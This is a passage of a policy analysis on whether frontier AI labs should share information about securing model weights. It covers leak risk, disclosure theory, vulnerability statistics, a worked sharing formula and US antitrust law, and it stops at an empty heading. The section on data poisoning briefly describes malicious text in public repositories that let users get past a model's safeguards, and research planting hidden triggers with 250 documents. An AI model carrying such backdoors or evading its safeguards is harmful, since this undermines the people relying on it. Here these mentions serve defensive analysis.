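A lab that shares a description of its defences relies on the security of whoever receives it. A state that wants to know how the best-protected lab guards its weights could steal the description from the least secure recipient. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that sensitive discussions accumulate in email, chat logs and shared documents. A recipient's copy could end up in all of these, where the sender can't check or delete it.

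Staff who change jobs create a similar problem. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people move between AI companies all the time and bring secrets with them. An engineer who leaves one of six labs that exchange security details may know about the defences of all six, rather than just one, and the other five never vetted the engineer or had an employment contract to enforce. RAND's experts thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees, who may not realise that what they know is secret.

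However, job changes also weaken the case for silence. The acknowledgements of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* include an Anthropic employee who used to work at Google and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Some knowledge of each lab's defences has probably already reached its rivals through people who changed jobs, without anyone deciding what to pass on. A lab that refuses to exchange information prevents only the disclosures it could have controlled.

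### One design, one flaw

If labs learn from one another, their defences may become alike, and a state that finds a flaw in the common design could use it against all of them. Suppose any design has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the state can exploit. The chance that the state can steal weights from all six of six labs is then 10% if they share one design, but one in a million if they use six independent designs.

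But the chance that the state can steal from at least one lab is about 47% with independent designs and only 10% with a shared one. Since one stolen frontier model could do great harm, the argument for variety needs a further premise. Perhaps a shared design would attract so much more effort, because one flaw would give access to all six labs, that the 10% would rise above 47%. Or losing six models might be much worse than losing one, which is most plausible for sabotage, where a state might want to disable every leading lab at once. However, scrutiny by six security teams could make a flaw in the shared design less likely.

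Defenders already use variety in their supply chains to guard against states. The *SL5 Standard* requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, a requirement it takes from a US National Security Agency (NSA) rule. RAND's top level for protecting insights calls for separate purchasing channels for different compartments, because a state may have compromised some supply chains but not others. But both measures create variety within a single lab, and labs can share a specification that requires it. Labs that never talk to one another can still share weak points if they buy the same chips.

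### Careless rivals

A lab may also hesitate to help a competitor that it considers reckless. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that without regulation, cautious labs adopt new safety measures and slow down, while reckless labs ignore them and pull ahead. The same could happen with security, since strict controls slow research. Advice from a careful lab might also make a careless one look safe enough to customers or governments that would otherwise have stayed away.

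The possibility of helping a reckless lab is a weak reason to withhold security advice. If the lab follows the advice, its weights become harder to steal, which protects everybody, and if not, it gains nothing. Brundage points out that countries with better controls on nuclear weapons help others to secure theirs, because almost nobody benefits from poorly secured weapons.

The stronger concern is that a lab that is careless with its own security will also fail to protect other labs' secrets. That would justify other labs telling it how to block an attack while withholding details of their own networks.

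### Separate channels to the government

A lab that tells its rivals nothing still needs warnings about attacks it has not seen. A government could supply these warnings through a separate channel to each lab. If one lab reported an intrusion, officials could compare the report with classified intelligence and warn the others without naming the victim or describing its systems. Unlike the proposed AI-ISAC, this arrangement would not require labs to deal with one another.

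Parts of it exist in the United States. By August 2026 the NSA had a key role in a voluntary programme for testing models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In December the agency announced that it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting" them, according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026).

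Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal it. The conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months. They were about the labs' research, not how they guard weights, but they suggest that labs will confide in the government when the stakes are high.

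In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo describes a plan in which intelligence agencies would use such channels to send regular and emergency reports on threats. The government would speed up clearances so that key staff could read the classified reports. Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems by attacking them with zero-days, physical intrusion, deception and an insider's credentials. Federal agencies would also design checks for staff with sensitive access. This might require changes to employment law, for which Nevo cites the nuclear industry as a precedent. The plan also includes ways for companies to exchange threat intelligence, and Nevo does not want to isolate labs from one another.

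### Powers that only a state has

Nevo doubts that companies will reach SL5 alone, because they bear only part of the harm from weak security. If an adversary hides a backdoor in a model and saves it for wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not fall. A company also puts itself at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security and its rivals do not.

A state has security capabilities that no company can buy, such as spying on hostile intelligence services, searching records that are closed to employers, and testing defences with its own secret hacking tools. The US government also has technology for tamper-resistant hardware, some of which it has not shared with industry. Nevo proposes that the government release more of this technology, and that it build and own SL5 data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Public-private partnerships would run the data centres, as they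 do the Energy Department's national laboratories.

Labs would still need to work together even with government help. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, reaching SL5 without losing productivity requires "unprecedented coordination" among AI companies, data centre providers and governments. Each lab could talk to the other parties separately, but a chip maker would then receive incompatible requests from different labs.

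### A map of every lab's weaknesses

Quarterly attacks on six labs would produce 24 reports a year on how to break into them. A government agency that kept these reports would have details of every lab's weaknesses. Like any other recipient, it would be another place from which those details could be stolen, even if the labs shared nothing with one another.

Governments have lost very sensitive files before. Brundage gives the example of Chinese hackers who stole millions of security clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management. Government vetting of AI staff would create more files of this kind. Nextgov, which published *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026), had reported in November that hackers had broken into an unclassified system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Reports on the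 labs' weaknesses would presumably be kept on classified systems, which are better protected. The agencies could also leave each report at the lab it describes and record only whether the lab had fixed the flaws.

A lab also has to consider what else the government might do with the information. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime", so a lab that admits a weakness may give officials a reason to block its next release. The public might welcome that, but it would discourage labs from being open about their weaknesses. The agencies would also face a conflict if they broke in through a zero-day they wanted to keep for spying, since they could lose the use of it by telling the lab how they got in. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, says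 that government involvement is probably necessary but "carries its own risks".

### Whether maximum security is worth its price

Some people, whom Brundage calls "security doomers", doubt that labs should attempt SL5 at all. They think that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage finds this view reasonable. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around a billion dollars, which shows how much a determined state will spend. Brundage estimates that no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none could accept a security measure that halved the speed of its research.

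Brundage nevertheless rejects the doomers' conclusion about weights, because the files are large and few people need to handle them directly. Companies also routinely protect the private keys for secure internet connections, even though billions of people rely on those connections. But he suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because a person can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. If he is right, many security details will leak in the same way, and a lab gains less by hiding them from its rivals. He wants companies to divide up the security problem and publish their results, so that no company has to pay for all the work.

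The experts RAND consulted about algorithmic insights also disagreed about how far security measures should go. Some with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds questioned the value of shielded and soundproofed rooms, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against states. The measures that would hurt productivity most, which at the top security level include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters, were very controversial. The two sides generally did not dispute the need for strong security or the disruption it would cause, but they disagreed about whether a given lab's secrets justified that much disruption.

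Delaying the decision is risky because the preparations take years. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies will probably build models that need SL5 before they reach SL5.

### Whether better security could do harm

A few writers think that better security at leading labs could make the race between them more dangerous. *Hot Take*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if anyone could steal any model, few would invest in training one because it would bring no lasting advantage. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, could dominate the others, so all of them would have a strong reason to race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* adds that a state has less to fear from losing the race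 if it expects to steal the winner's model, but does not claim that security does more harm than good.

*Hot Take* acknowledges a problem with its own reasoning. The reasoning implies that nobody should invest heavily while states can probably steal the results, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. The post also leaves out misuse, and says the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse.

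Theft can intensify a race too. Suppose a lab has a model that can do most AI research by itself, and its closest rival is 18 months behind. The lab could spend some of those months on safety tests, or on negotiating with the rival. If the rival steals the model, the lab may lose much of its lead at once and will feel pressure to skip both. The rival would still need enough computing power to catch up, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The racing argument would give a lab a reason to withhold security advice only if it wanted its rivals' models to stay easy to steal.

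## How much a thief gains from knowing the defences

The three views on sharing rest partly on different guesses about how much knowing a lab's defences helps a thief steal its model weights. Nobody seems to have measured this, so the best guides are two general theories of disclosure and some studies of flaws in ordinary software.

### Swire's model

The American law professor Peter Swire argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that two seemingly contradictory slogans are each right in some situations. One is the programmers' saying that there is no security through obscurity, and the other is the Second World War warning that loose lips sink ships. Disclosure can help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would have missed, and it can help defenders by teaching them a repair or alerting more of them to the problem. Each effect can be large or small, which gives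 four cases.

| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers gain little | Public domain | Open source |
| Attackers gain a lot | Military | Information sharing |

The case for openness assumes that disclosure tells attackers little, leads to better designs and spreads good defences to other people. Swire thought secrecy was useful more often than advocates of open source admit, because at least one of these assumptions often fails. An army, for example, can identify its own soldiers and order them to change their defences, so it gains little by making those defences public. Openness helps more when many strangers use a product and nobody can warn only the friendly ones or make them install a fix. A frontier lab is like an army in this respect when it deals with its own staff, but not when it deals with small labs or its suppliers' suppliers.

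The value of a secret also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the theory, gave the example of a pit hidden under leaves on a path. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but if that trespasser survives or has friends watching, the next one walks round it. The owner can restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones. A hidden camera stays useful for longer because trespassers can come and go without learning that it exists.

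Hackers can test a firewall or a popular program thousands of times with almost no effort and post what they learn. The US military was already reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers when Swire wrote the draft. Secrets also tend to leak when many people need to know them. If Microsoft told millions of customers how to repair its email program, hackers would almost certainly find out about the flaw.

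A frontier lab gains little by hiding how its public service and much of its software work, because anyone can probe the service and buy the software. It gains more by hiding the details of the enclave that holds the weights, since it built the enclave for itself and a thief who sets off an alarm may not get a second chance. But a thief who knew the enclave's exact equipment and settings could build a replica and practise on it first. The strongest attackers RAND describes, with budgets of up to $1 billion, could probably afford one. A complete configuration may therefore be much more useful to them than any single fact in it.

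In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004), the security specialist Adam Shostack raised two objections to Swire that apply to labs. First, he argued that it is very hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack, and that defenders who guess too low make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out. Second, information moves through an underground market as well as through public channels and restricted ones such as ISACs, and defenders don't know how good the underground market is. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard to make, and added that if attackers can manage with partial information, they are more likely to have enough already, which weakens the case for secrecy.

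The other objection came from Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, who thought Swire was wrong to treat computer security as essentially like physical security. People notice when somebody steals a chair, but may not notice when somebody breaks into their computer. This matters because defenders improve by learning from attacks. An intruder who copies a lab's network plan unnoticed may learn a great deal, while the lab learns nothing and goes on treating the plan as a secret.

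### Shevlane and Dafoe's account

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from the older debate over disclosing software flaws. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether those arguments apply to AI research.

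Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication adds little if attackers would discover the same thing themselves or hear it from one another. Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. For this reason, they warn against judging a disclosure only by its effect on the most capable attackers.

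This suggests that a published account of a lab's defences would most help attackers in the middle of RAND's scale. An OC1 amateur could not do much with a network plan, and an OC5 state might get the plan from a spy. A crime syndicate at OC3, or a state running one of its routine OC4 operations, might have the skill to use the plan but no spy to supply it. Publishing could therefore help some attackers even where the Chinese or Russian services would find out anyway, so their ability to find out is a poor reason to publish.

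Defenders might also have found the flaw on their own, and learning of it helps them only if a good fix exists and people can adopt it. Software flaws usually meet both conditions because the makers can often write a fix in weeks and distribute it over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only simple and complete fix was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

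Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were considering research that people could misuse, such as text generators, so the conclusion does not apply directly to advice on guarding weights. Most of that advice is defensive, so transferability matters more, their term for how easily someone can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. For instance, an attacker may learn from the design of a detection system how to avoid detection.

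They also ask researchers not to justify publishing something by saying that somebody else soon will, and to consider what would happen if the whole field followed the same rule. A lab that publishes its egress limit may reveal little, but if all the labs publish theirs, a thief can see which is the loosest.

### The five kinds of information

The two accounts together give a different answer for each of the five kinds of security information, from general principles to unfixed vulnerabilities.

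| Kind of information | What a thief gains | What other defenders gain | Nearest of Swire's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | Almost nothing | Little for a leading lab, more for a small one | Public domain |
| Control specifications | Little, except where they reveal gaps | A lot, especially for suppliers | Open source |
| A lab's configuration | A lot against that lab | Little beyond the specification | Military |
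| Incident reports | A lot before the repair, less afterwards | A lot | Information sharing |
| Unfixed vulnerabilities | A lot, at once | A lot for anyone who can repair or disconnect the product | Information sharing |

Specifications of security controls usually give a thief little help. A thief who reads that labs should cap outgoing data learns to compress the weights or take them out slowly, which any competent thief would already have thought of. The exception is a specification that describes a weakness nobody can fix soon, such as the missing protections in current AI chips. Such a weakness is more like the master keys than a software bug, because fixing it requires new hardware that may be years away.

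Configurations are the clearest case for secrecy. A lab gains little from a rival's floor plan because its own buildings, suppliers and staff are different, while a thief can use every detail. Secrecy achieves less if the thief already has the details. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on break-ins that Google's security consultants investigated in 2025, found that intruders were staying longer before discovery, as espionage groups and insiders looked for quiet, long-term access. An intruder who has spent months on a lab's network can map much of it without a leaked document.

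A lab also has commercial reasons for keeping its configuration secret. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the wish to be secure and the wish to beat competitors as largely independent motives. A way to run models on encrypted data might be safe to disclose but still be worth money to a rival. When a lab says something is too sensitive to share, outsiders can't easily tell which motive it has. Anthropic, for example, gave both reasons for redacting its security roadmap.

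An incident report's value to a thief changes over time and depends on what the report describes. Once the lab has closed the route an intruder used, describing it carries little risk and may protect others. Revealing how the lab noticed the intruder is riskier, because the alarm will keep working only while thieves don't know about it. A lab could therefore tell its rivals exactly how an intruder got in but stay vague about how it detected them, though the rivals would then lose the chance to copy a good alarm.

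The benefit of sharing an unfixed vulnerability depends mainly on who can act on it. If only the maker can repair the product, telling the maker brings most of the benefit. Telling five other labs as well adds five possible leaks, and helps those labs only if they can disconnect the product or watch it more closely until the repair arrives. Shevlane and Dafoe consider the case for public disclosure reasonable once the maker has had time to prepare a repair.

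### What happened when people published software flaws

Economists have studied whether publishing a software flaw makes companies repair it faster and whether it brings more attacks. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) examined repairs, using records from the website SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, an American centre that collects reports of flaws. It found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

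The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, casts some doubt on this result. It used data released by the same researchers to plot how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 stayed unpatched, and the curve appeared to contradict the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. But the curve doesn't separate the effect of publicity from differences between the flaws. If people tend to report the most serious flaws privately, for example, vendors may repair those first because they are serious.

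In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots, computers set up to attract hackers. Honeypots have no legitimate users, so all their traffic is suspect. The team picked 328 known flaws at random from a public database and counted the attempts to exploit each one in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They classed a flaw as secret until somebody published it, then as published, and as patched once a repair existed.

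Newly published flaws without a patch drew, on average, 0.74 more attacks per machine per day than flaws that stayed secret. That average is fragile because it comes entirely from the first three of eight comparisons between periods, and the other five together come to slightly less than zero. In a regression that allowed for fixed differences between flaws, the increase from publication was only about 0.11 attacks per day. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, so a few heavily attacked ones could change the results considerably.

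The effect of patches is less clear. The simple comparison showed 0.48 fewer attacks per day after vendors patched a flaw that was already public, while the regression showed 0.17 more. When the researchers also allowed for the time since each patch, attacks on known flaws fell sharply when a patch was released and then slowly rose again. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication if there was a patch and 40 days if there was not, apparently because the patch helped hackers work out how to exploit the flaw. Users who did not install the patch promptly were then in more danger than before.

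A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and spread to more targets, particularly when defenders had many other new flaws to handle. The total number of attacks did not change. That last result is reassuring for most companies but less so for a lab, which can't recover its weights after a theft and so has more to fear from an early attack than from many late ones.

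These studies support giving the vendor a head start, and economic theory suggests the same. In an earlier model by Arora, Telang and a colleague, setting a deadline for disclosure was better for society than permanent secrecy or instant disclosure, because it pushed the vendor to finish the patch.

The evidence is much less useful for deciding whether a lab should describe its own defences. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that honeypots can't show attacks aimed at a particular organisation or attacks by its own employees. Those are the main ways somebody would steal weights. The flaws were also in widely used products, so thousands of strangers needed the warning, but very few people need to know how one lab has arranged its enclave.

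### A worked example

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the size of a group affects the decision. Suppose a lab describes a defence to n other labs. Each recipient's risk of losing its weights falls by g = 2 percentage points. Each recipient has a probability p = 4% of leaking the description, independently of the others, so the chance of at least one leak is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

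A leak raises the risk of all n + 1 labs, including the one that shared, by h percentage points. Sharing reduces the total risk if

n × g > q × (n + 1) × h.

With five recipients, q is 1 − 0.96^5, or 18.5%. The benefit is 5 × 2 = 10 points and the expected harm is 0.185 × 6 × h, or about 1.11h. With 50 recipients, q is 87.0%, the benefit is 100 points and the expected harm is 0.870 × 51 × h, or about 44.4h. Points are added up across all the labs, so 100 points means one theft on average.

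| Recipients | Chance of a leak | Benefit | Cost if h = 1 | Cost if h = 5 | Cost if h = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 18.5% | 10 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 33.2 |
| 50 | 87.0% | 100 | 44.4 | 221.9 | 1,331 |

If a leak does little harm (h = 1), sharing with 50 labs has a net benefit of 55.6 points, compared with 8.9 for sharing with five. At h = 5, sharing with five labs still has a net benefit of 4.5 points, but sharing with 50 does far more harm than good. At h = 30, sharing with even one lab is not worthwhile.

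Large groups do badly because each new recipient makes a leak more likely and adds another lab that the leak would hurt, while the benefit grows only in proportion to the number of recipients. At h = 5, the best number of recipients is five, and sharing with more than 11 does net harm. The Frontier Model Forum's pilot also gives each member five recipients, but the match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers.

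The same formula covers publication. A published description is certain to reach thieves, so q = 1 and the condition becomes n × g > (n + 1) × h. With many readers, this is roughly g > h, which means the description must protect each defender who reads it more than it endangers them. General principles easily meet this condition because their h is close to zero.

If only the sharing lab uses the defence, a leak harms only that lab, and the expected loss is q × h. For a configuration with h = 30 and five recipients, that comes to 5.5 points, so each recipient would have to gain more than 1.1 points to justify sharing it. Recipients might gain that much from a specification, but the exact floor plan probably adds very little.

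The formula gives every theft the same weight, which is doubtful when one lab has a much more dangerous model than the others. Suppose h = 5, there are five recipients, and a theft from the sharing lab would do w times as much harm as a theft from any of the others. The harm from sharing is then 0.185 × 5 × (5 + w), which exceeds the benefit of 10 once w is above about 5.8. A lab that is far ahead may therefore be right to share less than its rivals do.

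The formula also leaves out who benefits. In the same case, sharing lowers each recipient's risk by 2 points and raises it by 0.9, while the sharing lab's risk only rises, by 0.9. The group as a whole is safer, but a selfish lab would share nothing and hope that the others did. A lab has a reason to share only if it expects useful information in return or cares about thefts from other labs.

The calculation also leaves out the risk that labs copying the same design will share its flaws. The value of p is a guess that depends on how well members have kept secrets in the past.

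Sharing may also have benefits that the formula misses. Fisher (2003) reported in *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks* that two Harvard researchers had developed a model in which companies that share data about attacks become less attractive targets. Thieves might then try fewer labs, which would make g larger than the direct value of the advice. The researchers expected many of the benefits to take time to appear.

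### When AI finds the flaws

AI can now find software flaws quickly, which affects both g and h. Attackers have become faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024. The estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, meaning that attackers exploited flaws an average of a week before a patch was released.

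Other figures show a similar trend. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from the discovery of a flaw to a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. These measures have different starting points, and none of them shows how much of the change is due to AI. A negative average, for example, could also come from spies using more zero-days.

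Releasing a patch still increases the number of groups that exploit a flaw. According to Help Net Security, at least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software in 2025 before patches were available, and three more exploited them after the patches came out in late July. The later groups may have been able to use the flaws only once others had found them.

For software flaws, faster discovery should reduce h in the long run, because a thief with a good model may find the same flaw within days without a leak. But a leak in the first few hours becomes more dangerous. Suppose a lab needs 30 days to repair a flaw. When a thief needed 9.7 months to turn a leaked description into a working attack, the lab would have finished long before the attack was ready. If the thief needs 10 hours, the lab is exposed for almost the whole 30 days. Even if AI helps the lab finish the repair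 in five days, the lab is exposed for more than four and a half of them.

The effect on g is also mixed. A warning is worth more to a lab whose AI can write and test a repair the same afternoon, but less if the lab's own models would have found the flaw that week anyway. The labs with the strongest models may come to need one another's reports of software flaws less, while smaller labs and suppliers need them more.

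In the worked example, the best number of recipients rises from five to 50 when h falls from 5 to 1. Since h falls once the members have repaired a flaw, this result supports the staged release that the Traffic Light Protocol allows. Faster discovery and repair would shorten the interval between stages, perhaps from months to days. A closed body that takes a week to approve a warning would then be of little use for software flaws.

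Much of the protection around the weights is physical or social, though. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that such systems are usually much harder to change than digital ones, and AI that repairs code doesn't help a lab replace a wall, a supplier or a trusted employee any faster. Secrets about these defences will therefore probably stay useful to a thief for longer than secrets about code. AI agents can try a lab's network thousands of times and learn from every failure, but somebody who tries to bribe a guard or enter the data centre still risks arrest on the first attempt.

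## What the law lets labs share and makes them disclose

The law limits labs' freedom to choose what they tell one another, a freedom that all three views on sharing assume. Competition law makes some exchanges between rivals risky, and newer AI laws require labs to describe their security and report certain incidents.

### Why exchanges between rivals are risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that exchanging information can raise antitrust concerns even without a formal agreement, because rivals who know one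 another's future prices or product plans may compete less hard.

A conversation about security can easily reveal such plans. Suppose two labs compare their weight enclaves, and one mentions how many chips its enclave will hold and when it will open. The other can estimate when its rival's next model will be ready and how many customers it could serve.

Felstead thinks most exchanges about safety, including shared incident reports, would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. But a lab that was sued would still have to pay for its defence. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and private plaintiffs who win can normally collect three times their losses. A cautious company lawyer may therefore advise against exchanges that are probably legal.

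*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 Just Security article, reports that employees of some leading developers often cite antitrust uncertainty as a central reason for not working together more. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been very cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article was written by people who helped develop a proposed exemption, so they have a stake in that explanation, but they acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also keep labs apart.

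The risk falls mainly on closed bodies, because only sharing within them requires competitors to talk in private. A lab that keeps its security details to itself makes no agreement with anyone, and a lab that publishes them usually acts alone.

### The 2014 statement and the 2015 act

Companies had similar worries about sharing ordinary cybersecurity information. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC responded with a joint statement that antitrust law did not, and should not, block legitimate sharing. They distinguished threat information from information about prices, output and business plans, according to the law firm Cooley's *FTC and DOJ*. They also reaffirmed a letter from 2000 in which the Justice Department had considered a power industry research institute's plan to share threat information among competitors.

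The statement explained how two agencies would enforce the law, but it could not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which says private companies do not violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure", or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The act does not protect price-fixing, or exchanges of information about prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

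The act was in force in early December 2026 but due to expire on 11 December. It had already lapsed twice. It first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It expired again on 30 January 2026, and President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). That renewal ran until 30 September, and a stopgap funding law then extended the act by about ten weeks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that banks, utilities and other industries wanted an extension to 2035.

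A long extension has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it. Paul wants the law to ban government pressure over social media posts, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). This dispute makes the act a poor basis for a new closed body, because labs could spend a year negotiating an agreement under it and find that the protection had lapsed before they signed.

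If the act lapses again, companies will lose the certainty it gave them, but sharing threat information will not become illegal. The 2014 statement and the rule of reason would still favour it.

### Three exchanges under the act

The act's definitions suit some exchanges between labs better than others.

An attacker's network address is the easiest case. Suppose a lab finds that someone at a particular address tried to copy its weights, and it gives that address to five rivals so they can block it. The address identifies a threat, so it is a cyber threat indicator, and blocking it is clearly a cybersecurity purpose. The lab could also describe the flaw the intruder exploited, since the definition of an indicator covers vulnerabilities and methods of exploiting them.

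It is harder to say whether the act covers a design for a weight enclave. The act defines a defensive measure broadly, as a device, procedure, technique or other measure applied to an information system to detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. Isolating the weights and limiting outgoing data seem to qualify, especially if the labs can name the kind of theft they want to prevent. An untested plan for a building is less clearly a measure "applied" to a system. Sharing costs, suppliers' prices or the number of chips a lab intends to buy is riskier still, because these details may fall within the act's exclusions. Labs could reduce the risk by having lawyers remove these details, or by giving them only to an independent engineer who combines the labs' designs into one specification.

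Labs that want to design an enclave together could also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. Partners that notify the authorities can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Just Security considers this process generally unsuitable for AI security because it requires a formal arrangement and the research moves too fast. That objection is good for an urgent warning but weaker for an enclave, which takes years to build.

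Data poisoning is the most doubtful case, because an attacker may not need to break into anything. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on this text, which let users get past its safeguards. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Labs that train on the same public websites could therefore benefit greatly from one another's warnings.

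The act protects such a warning only if poisoned text counts as a cybersecurity threat. The act's definition includes unauthorised attempts, made on or through an information system, to harm the integrity of information stored on such a system. Corrupting a training set arguably fits this definition, but the attacker may have had every right to post the text, and the lab chose to download it. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that existing antitrust protections do not necessarily cover attacks like this. They want the Department of Homeland Security to create an explicit protection so that nobody can treat these attacks as "competitively sensitive business information".

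Experts disagree about how large the gap is. Just Security says the act "does not cover the current set of risks". Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call there was a good argument that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI needs, but he still wanted Congress to update them, for example to mention distillation. The act excludes actions that only break consumer terms of service, which might be all that some distillation does.

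### Bills written for AI

In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute drafted a Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, modelled on the 2015 exemption. It would have allowed companies to exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk". Representative Bob Latta offered a longer version under almost the same name as an amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33. In July 2026 two senators and two representatives introduced another version, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

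The July bill would resolve most of the doubt about the three cases. Its definition of unauthorised access includes copying model weights, distilling a model by querying it systematically, and compromising a training set with manipulated data.

| What one lab tells another | The 2015 act | The July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's network address | Covered | Covered if the attack poses one of the listed risks |
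| A design for a weight enclave | Probably covered, but not costs or competitive plans | Probably covered, but not prices or costs |
| A data-poisoning method | Arguable | Covered if the attack poses one of the listed risks |

The bill's list includes help with biological or cyber weapons, and theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. A recipient would need internal controls on other uses of the information, so a security team could not simply forward a rival's report to the people planning the next product.

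Even if the companies met these conditions, the attorney general could ask a court to stop them by showing that their actions were likely to increase the listed risks overall. The court could therefore consider the danger of leaks. For instance, if labs sent detailed network plans to dozens of poorly protected companies, the government could argue that the exchange helped thieves more than defenders.

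The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists Google and Health-ISAC among the bill's supporters. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. The exemption does not appear to have become law by early December.

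The bill may be harder to pass because it also protects agreements to delay training or releasing a model, provided the companies notify the Justice Department first. Agreements to delay products are much closer than warnings about intruders to the conduct antitrust law exists to prevent. Congress could pass the provisions on sharing information without those on delays.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

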